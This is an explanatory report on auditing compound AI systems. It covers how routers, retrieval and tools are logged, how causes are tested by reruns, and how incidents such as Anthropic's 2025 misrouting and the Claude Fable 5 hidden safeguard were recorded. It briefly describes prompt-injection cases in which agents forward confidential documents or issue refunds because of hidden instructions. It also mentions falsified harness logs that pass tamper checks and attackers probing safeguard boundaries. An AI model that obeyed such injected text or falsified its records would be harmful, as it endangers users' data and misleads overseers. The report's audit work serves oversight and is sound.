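# Auditing AI systems that combine model routers, retrieval and tools

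## What an audit of a multi-step AI answer has to establish

A compound AI system produces an answer through several components, such as language models, a search index, software tools and a router, which chooses the model that handles a request. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues introduced the term in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024), after observing that developers increasingly got their best results from such combinations. According to the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a model that has been trained further but not connected to anything else is not a compound system.

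An audit of a multi-step AI answer has to establish how the answer was produced and which part of the system was responsible for it. With a single model, the auditor has one input and one output to examine, but in a multi-step system the final text also depends on which documents the search found, what the tools returned and how a later model changed an earlier model's draft. For this reason, Schmalbach (2026) argues in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* that an auditor needs more than the model's name.

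Suppose a travel insurer gives its staff an assistant of this kind. An employee asks whether a customer can claim for a cancelled ferry, and the assistant replies that the policy does not cover it, although a recent amendment does. The wrong answer would look the same whether the search index lacked the amendment, the search found it but ranked it too low, a model received it but ignored it, or a model wrote a correct draft that another model then made wrong.

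### The path of one request

An orchestration decision is a choice about which component runs next and what it receives. Fixed code, a trained classifier or a language model can make this choice. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) assigns these decisions to the system's control logic, which determines which component processes an input, what context that component receives and how the system combines intermediate results. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code sets the path, from agents, in which a language model directs the process and chooses its own tools, but one product can contain both.

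The employee's question first goes to the router. Anthropic notes that a language model or a more traditional classifier can do the sorting. In its example, common questions go to a small, cheap model and unusual ones to a more capable model. Amazon's Bedrock service, which Schmalbach surveys, predicts how well each model in a family would respond to a prompt and chooses one based on quality and cost. For the insurer, the orchestration decision is whether to treat a question about a ferry as routine.

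Next, a language model rewrites the question as a search query. If it changes "cancelled ferry" to "travel delay", the search may return passages from the wrong part of the policy. The next step is retrieval, which means searching a document store and placing selected passages in a model's input. Fixed code often selects the passages, for instance by keeping the five with the highest scores. A model can decide whether to search at all, as it does in OpenAI's web search when a developer enables it.

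The system may also call a tool, say a database that returns the customer's policy record. In a workflow, code makes this call every time, while in an agent, a language model decides whether to make it and fills in the arguments, such as the policy number and the date of travel.

A model can now draft the reply from the assembled input, which is the exact text and data it receives at this step. Microsoft's security guidance on monitoring AI systems lists the usual components as system and developer instructions, conversation history, tool outputs and retrieved content. Code typically combines these and decides what to cut when they do not all fit. Finally, a second model edits the draft. In the loop that Anthropic describes, one model writes while another evaluates the draft and sends back comments, so the evaluation can determine whether the draft is revised again. An editing model asked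 for a shorter reply could also delete the only sentence that mentioned the amendment.

The evidence an auditor needs to reconstruct a decision depends on which component made it. For a fixed rule, the source code and the inputs are enough. For a classifier, the auditor also needs the trained version that was running that day. A language model usually draws its output partly at random, so only a record made at the time shows which query it wrote.

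### The record and its reliability

Operators log this path in pieces. A span is the record of one operation, such as a search, with its query, start and end times, and the passages it returned. A trace is the linked set of spans for one request, and common standards allow it to combine spans from different vendors. Provenance is a broader record of the inputs, processes and parties an output derives from. A trace might show that a search finished just before drafting began, while provenance would connect a sentence in the answer to a passage, that passage to a version of the policy document, and that version to the team that uploaded it.

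An audit begins with the system's records, which are often less complete than the auditor would like. Microsoft gives the example of a research agent that fetches a web page containing hidden instructions and passes the text to an email agent, which then forwards confidential documents to outsiders. Conventional health metrics all stay normal because nothing failed or ran slowly. To reconstruct the event, an investigator needs to know what each agent received as input and where it came from. Schmalbach describes an invented case in which an AI legal assistant leaves an exception out of a contract summary. The prompt, the retrieval, a changed model version, a switch to a smaller model or a limit on output length could each explain the omission. An auditor would need a different log to check each explanation, and could test only some of them.

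As Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, only the record of a run shows what an agent did, while a configuration can show what it could do. For example, a rule that sends policy questions to the larger model is not evidence that the larger model handled a particular question.

The auditor then has to check whether the record is true and complete. Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event has a record). A log can pass one test and fail the other. In a teaching example, an agent's signed log lists three external emails and its signatures all verify, but the mail gateway shows four emails. The signatures authenticate the three entries but can't reveal that a fourth is missing. If a missing record would have settled the question, Zhao wants the auditor to return the verdict "undecidable"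 and name that record.

Software that nobody has tampered with can also produce incomplete records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for agent harnesses, the code that calls tools on a model's behalf. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the log. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, refused replies that contained several tool calls and logged neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 records lacked calls that the model had made, either for this reason or for one other. The researchers noticed only because they had kept a separate log outside the harness. They also made another harness write false records on purpose, and its tamper-detection check passed all 28.

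A genuine record can cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a verification service that fingerprinted public web pages. The service had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the service's size limit. The fingerprint of a truncated page is correct, but it is evidence only about the first part of the page.

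Suppose the insurer's trace lists the passages in the drafting model's input, and the amendment is not among them. How confident the auditor can be that the model received exactly those passages depends on who wrote the log and whether other evidence can confirm it. Even an accurate log does not establish that the model would have answered correctly with the amendment in its input. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five dimensions of auditability, which cover what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. An agent could do well on all five without the auditor being able to tell whether the amendment would have led to a correct answer.

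### Cause as the effect of a change

A step is a cause of an outcome if changing that step, with the rest of the system left to respond, changes the distribution of outcomes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, formalises the idea with the $do(\cdot)$ notation of causal inference, which marks a value that an experimenter sets, as opposed to one that somebody merely observes. Write $x_k$ for the recorded content of step $k$, $x'$ for an alternative, and $y$ for the outcome "the answer denies cover". Step $k$ is a cause of $y$ if, for some relevant $x'$,

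$$P(y \mid do(\text{step } k = x')) \neq P(y \mid do(\text{step } k = x_k)).$$

On both sides of the comparison, the steps before $k$ stay as they were and the steps after $k$ run again. In an example with invented figures, the auditor restores the ferry request at the drafting step and runs it twenty times with the recorded passages, and nineteen answers deny cover. In another twenty runs with the amendment added, four do. Adding the amendment lowers the estimated rate of denials from 95% to 20%, and the auditor can calculate a margin of error for that difference.

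The definition refers to distributions because one rerun proves little. Language models sample their output, and Shah notes that hosted models vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset of agent failures in which rerunning without any correction repaired 6.90% of them. An auditor who edits one step, reruns once and gets a correct answer may have found the cause or just been lucky.

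After changing one step, the auditor should also rerun the steps that depend on it. If the auditor swapped the passages but kept the old draft, the answer could not change. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding and repairing agent failures, replaces one step, keeps everything before it and recomputes whatever depends on it. The two runs also have to start from the same restored state and differ only in what the explanation names, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) require in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*.

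More than one step can satisfy the definition, and two steps may cause a failure only together. For example, the search may have missed the amendment and the editor may have removed a warning to check for recent changes, when getting either step right would have prevented the failure. Shah shows that testing such steps one at a time is misleading. Each step appears fully responsible if the auditor holds the other at its faulty value, but can appear irrelevant if the other is rerun each time. An auditor who reports "the cause" should therefore say what stayed fixed during the test.

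The order of events in a log does not establish which step caused a harm. Shah's example is a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issued the refund was closest to the harm, but it only carried out a decision made one step earlier. Counting across many logs does not establish the cause either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined which channel delivered the harmful instructions in a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from external services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled test cases used that channel to begin with. After adjustment, the data could not show an effect in either direction.

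Explanations of a single model fall short in a different way, because they don't cover the rest of the system. Feature attribution, the best-known family of methods, scores how much each part of an input influenced an output. Applied to the insurer's drafting model, it might correctly show that an old exclusion clause drove the refusal, but it could not show why the amendment never reached the model, because that happened in another component. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, find the same limitation across interpretability methods, which researchers developed mainly for static models rather than for decisions that build on one another.

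*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on a simple classification task and on runs by AI agents. The methods ranked input features consistently on the classification task. On the agent runs, they could indicate which kinds of behaviour went with success overall, but they did not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular run. A language model that read the full traces against a checklist was better at identifying specific breakdowns, and found that agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. This is still an association, of the kind that Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about. An auditor can use a trace to choose which step to test, but still has to run the test.

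### Where the auditor stands

What an auditor can establish depends on access. An outsider who has only the interface can repeat the ferry question, reword it, and measure how often the assistant gets it wrong today. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since it tests the whole system end to end and shows how the system behaves in practice. These tests reveal little about last month's answer, because the insurer may have changed the index or the model since. The outsider can also change only the question, and so can test only for causes that lie in the question. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) concludes that closer scrutiny requires access to the system's internal workings and contextual information about it.

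An outside auditor with access to the logs can follow the original request from step to step, look for gaps, and compare records written by different systems, such as the assistant's log and the database's own. But unless the auditor can also run the system from a chosen step, they can only propose a cause. Extensive access also does not make the evidence reliable. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat how much an auditor sees separately from whether anyone could have altered it, and they give logs under the provider's control the second-lowest of four grades, however many the auditor may read.

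Someone inside the operator is best placed to establish cause, because they can restore the old index, change one passage and run the rest again, but their findings are the least likely to convince anyone else. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank self-review lowest on their scale of independence, followed by review by a separate team in the same organisation, and rank an auditor whom another party appoints and pays highest.

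Even an insider cannot see inside an outside provider's service. OpenAI, for example, offers one product in which it runs the agent and saves its progress, and another in which the customer's own application controls the loop. An insurer using the first depends on OpenAI for part of the record. With the second, it can log every step its own code takes, but the model still runs on the provider's computers, and the insurer has to rely on the provider's report of which model ran.

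## Recording which model answered and why it was chosen

The requested model is the one a caller names, and the served model is the one that produces the output. The two can differ, and a customer's log may name only one. OpenTelemetry, a common tracing standard, has a separate field for each. An auditor who has both names still has to find out why the system chose the served model before holding anyone responsible for that choice.

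### How a request reaches a model

A learned router predicts how much a stronger model would improve on a weaker one before either has answered. Let $x$ be the request, and let $\hat q_S(x)$ and $\hat q_W(x)$ be the predicted quality of the stronger and the weaker model's answers. The router picks the stronger model when

$$\hat q_S(x) - \hat q_W(x) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. If the operator trades quality against money at a fixed rate $\lambda$, the threshold is $\tau = \lambda(c_S - c_W)$, where $c_S$ and $c_W$ are the costs of using each model. A price change can then move requests from one model to another even though nobody has retrained the router or either model.

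A cascade sends the request to a cheap model first and scores the actual answer $a_1$ with a function $g(x, a_1)$, instead of making such a prediction. If the score is high enough, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the request goes to a more expensive model. Since language models usually sample their output, the same request may be escalated on one run but not on another. An auditor can usually recompute a learned router's score from the stored request and the trained router. For a cascade, the auditor also needs the rejected draft and its score.

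Researchers developed both designs mainly to save money. FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) learned which combinations of models to use for which queries. Schmalbach recounts that its cascades could match a strong model at a much lower cost in some settings. RouteLLM (Ong and colleagues, 2024) used data on which of two answers people preferred to train routers that choose between a stronger and a weaker model. These routers also cut costs while preserving quality.

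LLMRouterBench (2026), a large benchmark that evaluates routing methods in a single framework, confirms that models have complementary strengths, so a good router could improve results. But many methods perform about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. An auditor who finds a high predicted score for the small model in a log knows why the router chose it, but not whether that model suited the question.

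The model, or how it runs, can also change without a router. For example, Google's "latest" names point to the newest release of a model, and Google switches them to each new release after giving notice. An insurer's code and its log of requested models could look the same before and after the switch.

Providers also sell capacity in tiers. If a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may process some priority requests at the standard tier, and the response shows which tier was used. This doesn't change the model, but it can slow the response, and the insurer's own code might then time out and send the question elsewhere.

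A fallback is a switch to another model or service after a failure, a capacity limit or a safety flag. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, can switch when a provider is down, has hit a rate limit or refuses a request on moderation grounds. It returns the name of the model that answered. In safety rerouting, a classifier flags a request and a different model, often a less capable one, answers it.

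Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before answering. Two answers from the same version of a model can differ because one was produced at a higher setting.

### The fields behind a routing decision

Suppose the insurer's log records only that a small model answered the ferry question. The router may have predicted an advantage of 0.08 for the large model, below the 0.10 threshold for using it, in which case the router's training is worth examining. A manager may have raised the threshold the week before to save money. The large model may have been unavailable for ten minutes, or an administrator may have left it off the department's list of models. Or a cascade may have tried the small model first and accepted a fluent but wrong draft. The log entry would be the same in each case, because it doesn't record why the small model's answer was used.

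To tell them apart, an auditor should ask for the following fields.

| Field | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Requested model, and whether its name is fixed or moving | What the caller asked for, and whether that could have changed without notice in the log |
| Served model, with its exact version | Which model to use in a rerun |
| Candidate models | Whether a better model was available to the router at all |
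| Scores for each candidate, and any rejected drafts | What the router or cascade predicted or judged |
| Threshold and routing mode | How the operator weighed quality against cost that day |
| Router version | Which trained router or set of rules to restore |
| Fallback, with its starting model, final model and reason | Whether the choice came from a failure, a capacity limit or a safety flag |
| Effort and capacity tier, both requested and used | Whether the same model ran under different conditions |
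| Safety action and category | Whether a safeguard blocked, changed or redirected the request |

The scores and the threshold are most useful together. If the predicted advantage was 0.08 and the threshold was 0.10, the router nearly chose the large model, and the auditor can count how many other requests were as close to the threshold. If the predicted advantage was 0.01, a small change in the threshold would not have changed the choice. Only reruns with the large model could show whether it would have found the amendment.

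An insurer that runs its own router can record all of these fields, but one that uses a provider's router can record only what the provider returns. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, returns the model it chose but not the reasons. Microsoft's Foundry router has modes that favour quality, cost or a balance of the two, so the insurer at least knows which mode it selected. Microsoft also warns that the smallest model in the pool limits how much text the router can accept. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of candidate models even when a large model answered, because a smaller one may have restricted the input.

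### Route receipts

Schmalbach proposes a standard form for part of this information, which he calls a route receipt. It is a compact record that accompanies an answer and describes how the service handled the request. Ten fields are compulsory:

- the version of the receipt format
- an identifier for the receipt
- an identifier for the request
- the time
- the type of model name (fixed, moving, router or unknown)
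- whether a fallback occurred
- whether a safety system intervened
- the type of region that processed the request
- whether the answer was complete
- a list of redactions

The receipt's fields for the requested model, served model, tier, effort setting, tools and chain of providers are all optional, so a receipt can be valid without naming the model that answered. Providers can add their own fields, but the basic format has none for candidates, scores or thresholds. Schmalbach omits these because he does not want receipts to expose proprietary routing logic, hidden reasoning or details that would help people evade safeguards. An auditor who wants the reasons for a routing decision would have to request them separately.

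The receipt also records when something did not happen, for example with a "no fallback" entry, so an auditor doesn't have to guess whether a blank means that nothing happened or that nobody was recording. Similarly, a provider that withholds a field must list it and give a reason, such as privacy, security or a trade secret, and can specify who may see it. End users would get short labels, such as a notice that the service used web search. Developers would see the served model or its general class, with broad reasons for any fallback. Administrators would see totals and trends, and auditors would get the fullest version, including the reason for each redaction.

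To show what a receipt would add, Schmalbach returns to his hypothetical legal assistant, which left an exception out of a contract summary. The company had requested the model by a name that can point to different versions over time. The receipt shows that the name pointed to a version dated 18 April, while the company had tested one dated 2 March. It also rules out a fallback, a tier change and truncated input. The team can now run the March version on the same six retrieved passages and compare the summaries. Until then, the new version is only a possible cause, since the exception may have been missing from all six passages.

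Schmalbach examined the public documentation of eight platforms as it stood on 29 April 2026. None documented a portable record of the full route for each answer, but most exposed parts of one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon reported the capacity tier. OpenRouter reported the model it used after a fallback. Google documented which model names were stable and which could later refer to a different model, and Microsoft documented its routing modes, but Schmalbach found no record from either company of the route for individual answers. The other two, vLLM and SGLang, are programs for running models on one's own machines. Their operators can see configuration and performance data, but the software does not produce a record of each answer's route by default.

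A gap in the survey means only that Schmalbach did not find the field in the documentation he consulted. His position paper includes no measurements of live systems, so it can't show how often moving names change or fallbacks happen. He suggests two follow-up studies. One would send fixed prompts to moving names over a period and log the version that answered. The other would trigger rate limits and errors on purpose, where the provider's terms allow it, and check whether the customer can see the resulting fallback. The receipt format is Schmalbach's own specification, and no standards body has backed it.

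The survey was soon out of date in at least one respect. In April, Anthropic's documentation described no full record of a fallback. By mid-June it described one for safety fallbacks, and by November it had added the reason for each switch. An auditor should consult the documentation that was current when the answer was produced, because the meaning of a missing field can change from month to month.

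### The 2025 misrouting at Anthropic

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens (small units of text) at once, according to a summary of its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a change in load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more of them to the wrong servers. The error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports.

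A customer's log would have correctly listed Sonnet 4 as both the requested and the served model. The difference was in the servers' configuration. Even the fields that Schmalbach found in Anthropic's documentation the following April, such as the capacity tier, would not have exposed the error. A route receipt would not have exposed it either, because it leaves out the layout of a provider's infrastructure.

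The time of a request would have been more informative. According to the published figures, a random Sonnet 4 request had roughly a one in six chance of going to the wrong server during the worst hour, compared with one in 125 in the early days of the bug. A misrouted request could still get a good answer, so these figures don't measure the chance that a particular answer was bad.

About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was also sticky, meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. Bad answers clustered within certain conversations would therefore fit this bug better than bad answers scattered at random, but only Anthropic could confirm whether a given request had gone to the wrong type of server.

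Two other bugs overlapped with the misrouting, and neither changed the model's name. According to InfoQ, a misconfiguration corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while a fault in a compiler, which translates code for the hardware, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic identified these problems in stages. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), it listed two resolved bugs on 9 September and said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. It added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later and linked to the full postmortem on 17 September. An auditor who had saved only the first notice would have had no dates for the Opus 4.1 problem, which InfoQ places between 25 and 28 August.

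Anthropic's engineers had trouble finding the cause. According to the postmortem quoted in Willison (2025), privacy controls limited their access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The company's evaluations also did not show the decline that users reported. A customer who had kept the full request, the answer and the request identifier would have had evidence that the engineers could not freely look up.

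### Configuration changes in Claude Code

Claude Code users encountered a different set of problems in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced their complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API, through which programs call the model directly, was unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because the high setting sometimes made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request) to keep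 final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The model names did not change, so a log of requested and served models would not have revealed the problem. Unlike the 2025 misrouting, though, all three changes left evidence in the requests Claude Code sent, which a customer could have found by logging those requests in full. Claude Code sends the effort setting to the API with each request, and under the bug it also sent an instruction to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. The new length limit was in the system prompt.

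An operator can also test a change like the length limit after finding it. Anthropic did this with ablations, removing individual lines of the system prompt and measuring how the output changed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although earlier tests over several weeks had shown no decline. The three changes had also affected different groups of users on different schedules, so together they looked like a general loss of quality. For an audit, the useful record would have been a dated list of configuration changes to compare with each user's requests.

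### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that it intended users not to notice. The company wanted to limit the model's help with building advanced language models, for example with the software for training them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card, the document that Anthropic published about the model. When a request fell into this category, Fable 5 would not hand it to another model. Anthropic would make its answer less effective instead, by methods that included:

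- changing the prompt
- applying steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small part of the model

A customer's log would have shown Fable 5 as both the requested and the served model, with an ordinary completed answer. If Anthropic had changed the prompt after receiving it, the customer's copy would not have included the change. If Anthropic had used steering or fine-tuning, the model name would have been only loosely accurate, because the model that answered would have behaved differently from the one other customers were using. An auditor could not have told from such a log whether a poor answer had been deliberately weakened.

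Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the share could be far higher for a laboratory whose work falls in the restricted area. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes critics' worry that the secrecy would keep academics from benchmarking the model or using it for research in the public interest. The worry is reasonable, because a researcher who saw a low score on a machine-learning task could not have told how much of it was due to the safeguard.

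Within days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company told Fortune that flagged requests would now fall back openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason.

In the first version of the new record, described in the 16 June version of Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal included the policy area that had caused it, such as cybersecurity or frontier language models. But if the customer had set up a fallback and Opus 4.8 answered, the response included the names of both models but not the policy area. The customer would know that a safety classifier had declined the request, because nothing else could trigger this kind of fallback, but not which policy area was involved. By November the record of the switch also included the policy area,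 according to a later version of *Refusals and fallback*.

Under the original design, Anthropic could have kept the safeguard secret only by issuing a false route receipt or none at all. The receipt's safety field is compulsory, so the company would otherwise have had to enter that a safeguard had intervened or that it was withholding the information. Either entry would have alerted the customer. A later part of the audit covers how outsiders can test a provider's claim about the model it served.

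### Safety rerouting in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, open rerouting had become routine at Anthropic. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* sets out the rules for Opus 5.5, which may switch to Opus 4.8 for requests that look like offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits. It switches to Opus 5 for risky biology requests and some work on frontier language models. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get a refusal rather than a switch to another model. The developer documentation also describes a fallback from Sonnet 5.5 to the older Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Model Report* (2026) dates Sonnet 5.5 to September.

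In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests to Opus 5.5 switch automatically to a less capable model unless the user turns this off. The user gets a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the less capable model until the user selects Opus 5.5 again. On the API, the customer has to enable fallbacks. Without them, the log shows a refusal from the requested model. The call itself succeeds, so a monitoring system that only counts errors will miss the refusal.

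With fallbacks enabled, the API's response is fairly close to a full record of the switch. Anthropic documents a main field for the model that produced the answer, a marker at the point where one model took over from another, and a list of every attempt, called `usage.iterations`. The marker names both models and the policy category. In four situations, though, a careless log would mislead an auditor:

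- *Later turns in a conversation.* After a fallback, the API remembers for about an hour which model took over and may send later messages straight to it. Those responses carry no marker, because no model declined anything on that turn. The list of attempts still shows that a fallback model answered, but the original reason is in an earlier response, so the auditor needs the whole conversation.
- *Streamed answers.* When the API sends an answer piece by piece, the first piece names the model that started writing. If a safeguard stops that model midway, another continues from the partial text. A log that keeps only the first piece will credit the whole answer to the wrong model, when in fact two models wrote it.
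- *Answers sent whole.* If a safeguard stops the first model midway through an answer that is not streamed, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts afresh. The list of attempts still includes the tokens the first model produced, but the response does not include what it wrote.
- *Busy fallback models.* If the second model has reached its rate limit or is overloaded, the API returns the first model's refusal. A customer could then get an answer to a flagged request at noon and a refusal at one o'clock without any change to the safeguards.

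The category also explains fairly little. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe monitors Opus 5's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the input and the output. The documented API response includes neither the probe's score nor the classifier version. In the default mode, Anthropic also chooses the fallback model on its own servers and does not publish the routing for each model. Customers who want to know in advance can name up to three fallback models.

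Text the user didn't write can trigger a switch, because the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. In the insurer's case, an employee might ask a harmless question about a contamination exclusion, and the search might return a technical passage about toxic agents. If the biology classifier flagged that passage, Opus 5 would answer in place of Opus 5.5. The log would list the category as biology, but the employee's question wouldn't explain why, so the auditor would need the assembled input for that step.

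The record also varies by platform. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) tool for evaluating models, records which model served each response. But according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting when the model runs through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft's Azure. AWS's Bedrock documentation describes a refusal from Fable 5 that includes a category and an explanation. The same test could therefore produce an older model's answer on one platform and a refusal on another, and anyone comparing the results would need to know which had happened.

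### How much of the router to disclose

There are good reasons to keep some of this from users. A scoring formula can be a trade secret, and an exact safety threshold would help an attacker stay just below it. Anthropic's developer account gave another reason during the Fable 5 dispute, in a post that the user frb reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The company said it could release an invisible safeguard sooner and target it more narrowly, with very few false positives, whereas a visible one takes time to make robust against people probing it.

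The concern about probing applies even if the provider discloses only that a switch occurred. An attacker can reword a request repeatedly and watch for the switch, learning a little about the boundary each time. Schmalbach proposes handling secrecy in general by giving different audiences different views. A user would see that a safety restriction applied, while an auditor could examine the sensitive details in a controlled setting. This protects thresholds and formulas, which few users need, but it does less to prevent probing because an attacker can still watch the label shown to users.

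But hiding the switch harms an audit much more than hiding the threshold. If the provider hides only the threshold, the insurer's auditor still knows that a safeguard changed the route and can ask for more information. If the provider hides the switch, the auditor has no reason to ask and may blame the search index or the prompt for something the provider did on purpose.

Anthropic has since made probing more expensive while leaving the switch visible. In June, it did not charge for refusals that arrived before any output. By November, it was charging for them in three categories, including biology and frontier language models, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the categories in which it measures few false positives, but customers also pay when a harmless request is mistakenly flagged in one of them.

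## Recording what was retrieved and what the tools returned

To find out whether the drafting model ignored the ferry amendment or never received it, an auditor needs records of every step between the employee's question and the model's input. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,500 runs of five open-source systems for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs with at least one faulty stage before the model that wrote the answer. Faulty stages didn't always lead to wrong answers, though. They occurred in 37% of all runs, and more than a third of those runs still ended in a correct answer.

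### From the question to the assembled input

Retrieval depends on an index, a searchable store of passages cut from the documents. If a document is missing from the index, no later stage can find it. The index may also contain badly cut passages. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring RAG Systems*, describe a bug in one system that let the first passage of a document grow larger than intended. They studied 654 configuration problems in ten systems, and in a third of the problems the symptom appeared at a different stage from the cause.

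The model that rewrites the question may add a constraint the user didn't ask for, as in an example from Naveed and colleagues. If the insurer's rewriter added "annual policy" to the ferry question, the search could favour the wrong documents. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the original query with the rewritten one.

A keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the query, so it may miss an amendment that refers only to "sea crossings". An embedding search can find it anyway, because it turns the query and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) that are meant to reflect their meaning. A common measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity,

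$$s(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

where $q$ is the query's vector and $d$ is the passage's. The scores depend on the embedding model that produced the vectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that re-embedding the documents with a different model silently invalidates earlier comparisons, so the record should include that model's name and version.

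A permission filter removes documents that the user has no right to see. If the amendment is in a folder closed to the employee's department, the filter will remove it, which may be what the insurer intended. In systems that filter before the search rather than after it, the amendment never appears among the candidates. This looks like a failed search unless the log includes the filter and the employee's access rights at the time.

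A reranker then reorders the candidates with a slower but more accurate model. In a sample pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the search returns 200 candidates and only the best eight go to the language model. If the reranker moved the amendment from fifth place to ninth, a log of the eight selected passages would not include it.

The code that assembles the input may drop or shorten more passages to save space. *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a system that limits the total length, the space for each section of a document, and how much the passages repeat one another. The limit on repetition could easily remove an amendment, since amendments often repeat most of the clause they replace. The system does log every candidate passage as selected or rejected, with the reason.

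Even if the amendment gets into the input, the other passages can affect the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieving more passages put the right evidence into the input more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined. The auditor therefore needs the whole assembled input in its original order.

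| Stage | Fields to record | How a lost amendment would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Index snapshot, rules for cutting documents | The snapshot does not contain it, or contains only half of it |
| Query rewriting | Original and rewritten query, rewriting model | The new query has an extra constraint or lacks the word "ferry" |
| Search | Search settings, embedding model and version, candidates with scores and ranks | It is in the snapshot but not among the candidates |
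| Permission filter | Filter, and the user's access rights at the time | The employee had no right to see it |
| Reranking | Reranker version, ranks before and after | It fell from fifth place to ninth |
| Cutoff | Cutoff rule, candidates just below it | It came ninth and the system kept eight |
| Truncation | Reason for each removal, text before and after shortening | It made the cutoff, but the code removed it as a repeat |
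| Placement | Final assembled input in full | It is present, so the fault came later |

*RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for comparing such systems, makes a similar distinction when it diagnoses wrong answers. It first checks whether the evidence was among the top-ranked passages and then whether it reached the model's input.

When the amendment reached the model intact, the auditor should not blame the search. Naveed and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that tells an employee the documents contain nothing about the length of parental leave, although the model had received a passage stating the number of days. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

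### Candidates that missed the cutoff

Storing the full text of 200 candidates for every request would be expensive, but their identifiers, ranks and scores take up little space. An operator could keep those for every candidate and the text only for the few just below the cutoff. If the amendment came ninth with almost the same score as the eighth passage, a slightly looser cutoff would have included it. If it came 150th, the problem is more likely to be the query or the embedding model.

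A list of rejected candidates is no help if the search never found the amendment. *Re:CAP* (2026), a study of how much relevant material retrieval finds, analysed 86 queries on which its own method had done worse than plain search. It found that 98.6% of the relevant documents its method missed were never candidates. Nearly all of them came from one dataset with almost 500 relevant documents per query, so the share could be very different for an insurer looking for a single amendment. When the amendment is missing from the candidates, the auditor has to search the saved index directly to check whether it is there and, if so, which wordings of the query would find it.

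### Why a document identifier is not enough

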